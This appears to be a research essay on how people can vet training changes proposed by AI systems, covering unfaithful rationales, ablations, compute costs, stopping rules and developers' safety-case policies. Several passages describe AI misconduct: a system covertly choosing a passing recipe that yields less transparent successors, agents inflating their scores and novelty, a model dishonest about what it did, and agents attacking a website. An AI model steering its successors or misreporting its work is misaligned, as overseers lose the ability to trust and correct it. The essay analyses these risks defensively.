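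The approver's engineer should therefore choose the ablations, or at least add some to the system's list. The engineer also has to add explanations, because Guo's rule can't find a cause that nobody has listed. If the system lists only the loss term, the warm-up and the filter, no calculation will identify retuning the learning rate as a possible cause.

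## How much of the decision the written reasons can carry

Even after the gain in the invented example has replicated, the approver doesn't know whether the proposing system chose the loss term for the reason it gave. This can seem not to matter anymore, since the gain exists whatever led the system to try the change.

### The case for ignoring the reasons

Reliabilist philosophers would agree, since they hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. People trust a thermometer that has always matched other thermometers, even if they can't explain how it works. Oh and Jin consider a reliabilist objection, based on work by Durán, to their argument about opaque scientific models, and they accept part of it. They agree that when a model's output is a prediction, a person can be justified in believing it "with no further account of why". An approver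 who only wants to know what the recipe will score in another run of the same kind is asking for a prediction, and independent reruns are a good way to get one.

People don't reliably report their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied that it could have had an effect. Machine-learning engineers used batch normalization for years with a doubtful explanation of why it worked. If a company accepts proposals from people whose explanations may be wrong, it seems unfair to demand more from an AI system.

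The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because one system can make a large share of all the proposals. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Suppose fifty accepted changes each shift some unmeasured property of a model by one unit. If fifty people with unrelated habits propose them, increases and decreases are equally likely and partly cancel, so the total shift is typically about √50, or 7 units, compared with 50 units if one system with one habit proposes them all.

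A defender of the results-only view can answer that measuring the accumulated shift is easier than finding out why the system proposed each change, but this works only for properties that someone has thought to measure.

### What the tests leave out

Some properties appear before anyone has thought to measure them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists what the company's models could do as their average loss on held-out data fell. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use written reasoning productively. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will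 be and may not be testing for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The same article reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

This is a strong argument for broad tests and small steps, but a weak one for requiring faithful reasons. Even if the system did choose the loss term because of rare words, the approver couldn't use that reason to predict what other effects a lower loss will have.

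The argument from scale has a similar limit. An explanation can predict what a change will do in a large model only if it is true, and whether the system thought of it before or after the choice doesn't affect the prediction. Oh and Jin distinguish explanations of how something possibly works from explanations of how it actually works. A faithful account of a model doesn't provide either on its own. To be even a serious candidate, it must fit established theory, agree with evidence from systems whose structure is known, or be testable. By that standard, a post hoc explanation that has held up under ablation is more useful to an approver than a sincere one that nobody has tested.

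Faithfulness does still affect how much a result supports an explanation. Take an explanation that the approver initially gives a 20% chance of being right. Suppose that a change based on a right explanation raises the score 80% of the time, and a change based on a wrong one does so 20% of the time. If the system really made the change for the stated reason, the replicated gain is evidence for that reason, and the chance that it is right becomes

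0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

If the system picked the winning recipe first, and would have composed a fitting explanation for any winner, the gain is no evidence for the explanation. Its chance stays at 20%. Now add independent ablation tests that a right explanation passes 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time:

| Evidence so far | Reason drove the choice | Reason composed after the choice |
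|---|---|---|
| Replicated gain | 50% | 20% |
| One ablation passed | 90% | 69% |
| Two ablations passed | 99% | 95% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. How a reason came about matters a great deal before anyone has tested it and very little after several good tests. Tests are scarcest for large models, so not knowing whether the reason was faithful is most harmful to an approver there.

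### When several recipes would pass

The best argument for faithful reasons is that a system could favour an outcome without disclosing it. Suppose a system tries forty recipes and ten meet the required score. Those ten differ in some property that nobody tests, such as how openly the finished model writes down its reasoning. If that property is normally distributed and unrelated to the system's choice, the chosen recipe is expected to be average. A system that favours less open models could choose the lowest of the ten, which is expected to lie 1.54 standard deviations below average. The recipe would pass every replication because its score is real, and an ablation could confirm the stated mechanism, but the system's stated reason for choosing the recipe would still be false.

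An approver can reduce this risk without finding out the system's real reason. If an engineer draws one of the ten recipes at random, a hidden preference can't affect the draw. But the system still decided which forty recipes to try, so the engineer should add some from people or from an unrelated system. Adding recipes takes more runs, and drawing at random gives up any good judgment behind the system's choice, so these steps are worthwhile mainly for changes that could affect oversight.

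It is unclear how likely such a preference is. The agents in InnovationEval inflated their scores and their novelty, which is very different from steering a successor. But dishonesty about completed work has already stopped a release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done (quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Whatever its motives, a system with that fault would be a poor source for a claim that its written reasons are complete.

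The approver doesn't need a faithful rationale for an ordinary change that someone has tested thoroughly at the scale where it will be used. The need grows as the planned run moves away from the tested conditions, and it is greatest when the change could weaken the tests themselves.

### What an explanation does to its reader

Early studies of people working with AI advice suggest that reading the reasons can do harm even when approvers also check the results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further and made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

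Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with AI advice. People followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made it much easier to check. In a write-up, a sentence that gives the ablation, the run numbers and the two scores would help, but the invented sentence about rare words would not, because checking it takes days.

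In the 2026 experiments by Mayne and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues, AI models read the explanations, and some explanations misled even the strong models. If the same is true of people, an approver's expertise may not be much protection, though one expert reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study was not misled by a weak paper.

None of these studies tested people who approve training changes. Judging a review takes seconds, while approving a training change can take days. Still, an easy precaution is to make approvers think for themselves, for instance by having them decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did, although participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best.

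For a proposed training change, an approver could follow this order:

1. An engineer prepares a results sheet from the run record, with the differences between the two recipes, every score, the number of runs and the compute used. It contains no reasons.
2. The approver writes down the gain they believe, the possible causes they can think of and a provisional decision.
3. The approver reads the write-up.
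4. If the decision changes, the approver notes which piece of evidence changed it.

For the invented proposal, the sheet would list a new loss term, a longer warm-up and a data filter next to two scores. An approver who saw only the sheet would probably ask which of the three changes mattered, but might never ask after reading that the loss term "acts on this overconfidence directly". The write-up can legitimately change the decision by pointing out a risk or a log entry that the approver missed, but a more persuasive account of the same numbers isn't a good enough reason to change it.

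### What the checks cost

Testing all eight combinations of the three invented changes, with five seeds each, takes 40 runs. If each run uses a thousandth of the compute of a production run (the full-size run that trains the model a company will use), all 40 together use 4% of the compute of a production run. If each uses a tenth, together they use as much compute as four production runs.

If engineers increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of that number. A run with a thousandth of the production run's compute then trains a model about 32 times smaller than the production model, rather than 1,000 times smaller, and a run with a tenth of the compute trains one about 3 times smaller.

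The engineer can save compute by asking fewer questions as the runs get larger:

| Stage | Runs | Size of each run | Cost in production runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations, five seeds each | 40 | 1/1,000 | 0.04 |
| Old and new recipe, five seeds each | 10 | 1/100 | 0.10 |
| Old and new recipe, one seed each | 2 | 1/10 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | **52** | | **0.34** |

The two largest runs can't confirm the 1.5-point gain, because with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two single runs has a 95% margin of about 2.2 points. The runs can still reveal a breakdown like the one Zhao and colleagues saw when they tried HybridNorm on a larger model.

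The engineer can also halve the number of training runs by testing only four of the eight combinations, the three recipes with a single change and the one with all three. The engineer then estimates the loss term's effect by averaging the results of the two recipes that contain it and subtracting the average of the two that don't. However, this estimate also includes any interaction between the warm-up and the filter, so it will be too high if those two changes strengthen each other.

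Whether a check is worth running depends on what it protects. Suppose a bad change would waste one production run and the check would certainly catch it. A check that uses 4% of a run's compute then saves compute on average if the chance of a bad change is above 4%. GPT-6-sol's proposals in Lin and colleagues' experiments made the model worse far more often than that. Those were untested ideas, so the risk is lower for a change that has already replicated, but 4% is a low threshold. Using the full 0.34 of a run saves compute on average only if the chance of a bad change is above 34%, or about 11% if three later models will use the same recipe. Testing all the combinations at a tenth of full size takes more compute than the run it protects, so compute savings alone could justify it only if many later runs depended on the answer.

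These sums leave out people's time and the harm an unsafe model could do. Developers already accept high costs to prevent such harm. OpenAI's expanded monitoring, for example, adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An approver can skip the 40 runs by trusting the write-up, but somebody should then record that the decision rests on an untested explanation.

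### A decision table

The table sets out one reasonable policy. In rows four through six, each check applies in addition to those in the rows above.

| What someone other than the proposing system has checked | What the approver may rely on | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the approver has only read the write-up | The description of the idea | Refuse, and ask for the run record |
| The run record, which has gaps or contradicts the write-up | Only the claims that the record supports | Refuse until someone resolves the differences |
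| The run record, which matches the write-up | That the runs took place, and how many others there were | Approve the replication runs only |
| Replication and side-effect tests at one model size | The whole recipe at that size, for the behaviours tested | Approve at small scale, with no parts added or dropped |
| Ablations, and a steady gain at two or more sizes | Which parts contribute at those sizes | Approve the next size up, with a stopping rule |
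| A test of the intermediate step in the explanation | The explanation, under similar conditions | Approve a larger step, with a stopping rule |
| Any of these, but the change could weaken monitoring or safety tests and the choice claim is in doubt | Tests that the system neither saw nor designed | Refuse, or have someone else choose among the passing recipes |

The approver has to judge how large a step to allow. The invented proposal's result has replicated at only one size, and its ablations were too imprecise to show what the loss term does. This evidence is too weak to support the proposal's final sentence, which recommends the recipe for the next training run. The approver could refuse that run and approve the ten runs at a hundredth of full size.

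OpenAI made a similar decision about a whole training run in August 2026. Help Net Security reported that, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated at smaller scale to gather evidence of alignment.

A stopping rule specifies in advance which measurements will end a run, who checks them and which checkpoint the engineers will return to. For the invented recipe, the rule might end the run if the loss jumps and doesn't recover within a set number of steps, or if the loss on one kind of text, such as text in a smaller language, rises clearly above the old recipe's curve. It shouldn't end the run just because the new recipe is behind halfway through, since Wen and colleagues found that loss curves can cross late in training.

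Repeated checks also cause false alarms. If ten independent checks each have a 5% chance of stopping a healthy run, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Lowering each check's chance to 0.5% reduces the total to about 5%, but a real problem then has to be larger to be detected. When the checks are for a dangerous behaviour, the approver may prefer to accept more false alarms.

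### What developers say they require

Developers have begun to describe what must happen before they train a model, but their rules mostly concern the risk of a whole training run. The most detailed public account is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

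The guidelines move the review earlier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that the industry's older frameworks concentrated on finished models. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote that OpenAI now prepares safety cases before reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to raise capabilities meaningfully. This condition is difficult to apply when an AI proposes the change, because someone has to estimate before the run how much the new recipe will raise capabilities, and the main source for that estimate may be the AI's own write-up.

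Several of the guidelines would help an approver check such a write-up. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how the review works. After the training team finishes its safety case, another team member writes a dissent that looks for flaws and independently assesses the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research for the run, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the case. A new finding that might invalidate it triggers a plan to pause the affected runs.

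Requiring a written dissent for each AI-proposed change is a good way to counter the effect of persuasive explanations, because the approver sees the objections along with the argument. Writing one could take little effort, but its quality will be limited by the writer's access to the run record, and an AI-written dissent may miss the same problems the proposing system missed.

The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI also recommends tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts and wants to keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. The storage rule protects part of the run record, and hiding the reasoning from graders removes one incentive for a model to write reasoning that looks good. Engineers should also be able to find everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as generating data or grading,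 according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. It would make sense to include any training changes the model had proposed.

卜's report describes ablations as a way to find the root cause of serious misbehaviour after an incident, but an approver of AI-proposed changes needs them before the run. Thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants approvers from beyond a single level of management, including the board and technical staff, and worries about relying on a list of risks.

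Later statements put more weight on what a model's reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and from there to external release. The company also evaluates how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat counts as easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) proposed shared capability thresholds for the industry, with monitorability as the focus of the criteria for passing the first one. These criteria come close to requiring faithful reasoning traces, at least about misconduct, but a model could meet them and still give a post hoc justification for a loss term.

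Outside assessors may be better placed to check such claims. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Both questions bear directly on the worry about undisclosed preferences. Thezvi argues that the agreements give less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

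In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement. Asianet Newsable reported in *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* that his proposal would require companies to assess safety, alignment and security before training a new frontier model, and to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait and has postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January.

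A waiting period gives approvers time that they increasingly lack. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attribute much of the increase to help from AI. Fourteen days is plenty for small experiments. At the 45 chip-hours that Lin and colleagues needed for a single run, the 40 runs for the invented proposal would take 1,800 chip-hours, or about two days on 40 chips. But the wait applies only once to each new model, which may then propose hundreds of changes, each with its own write-up.
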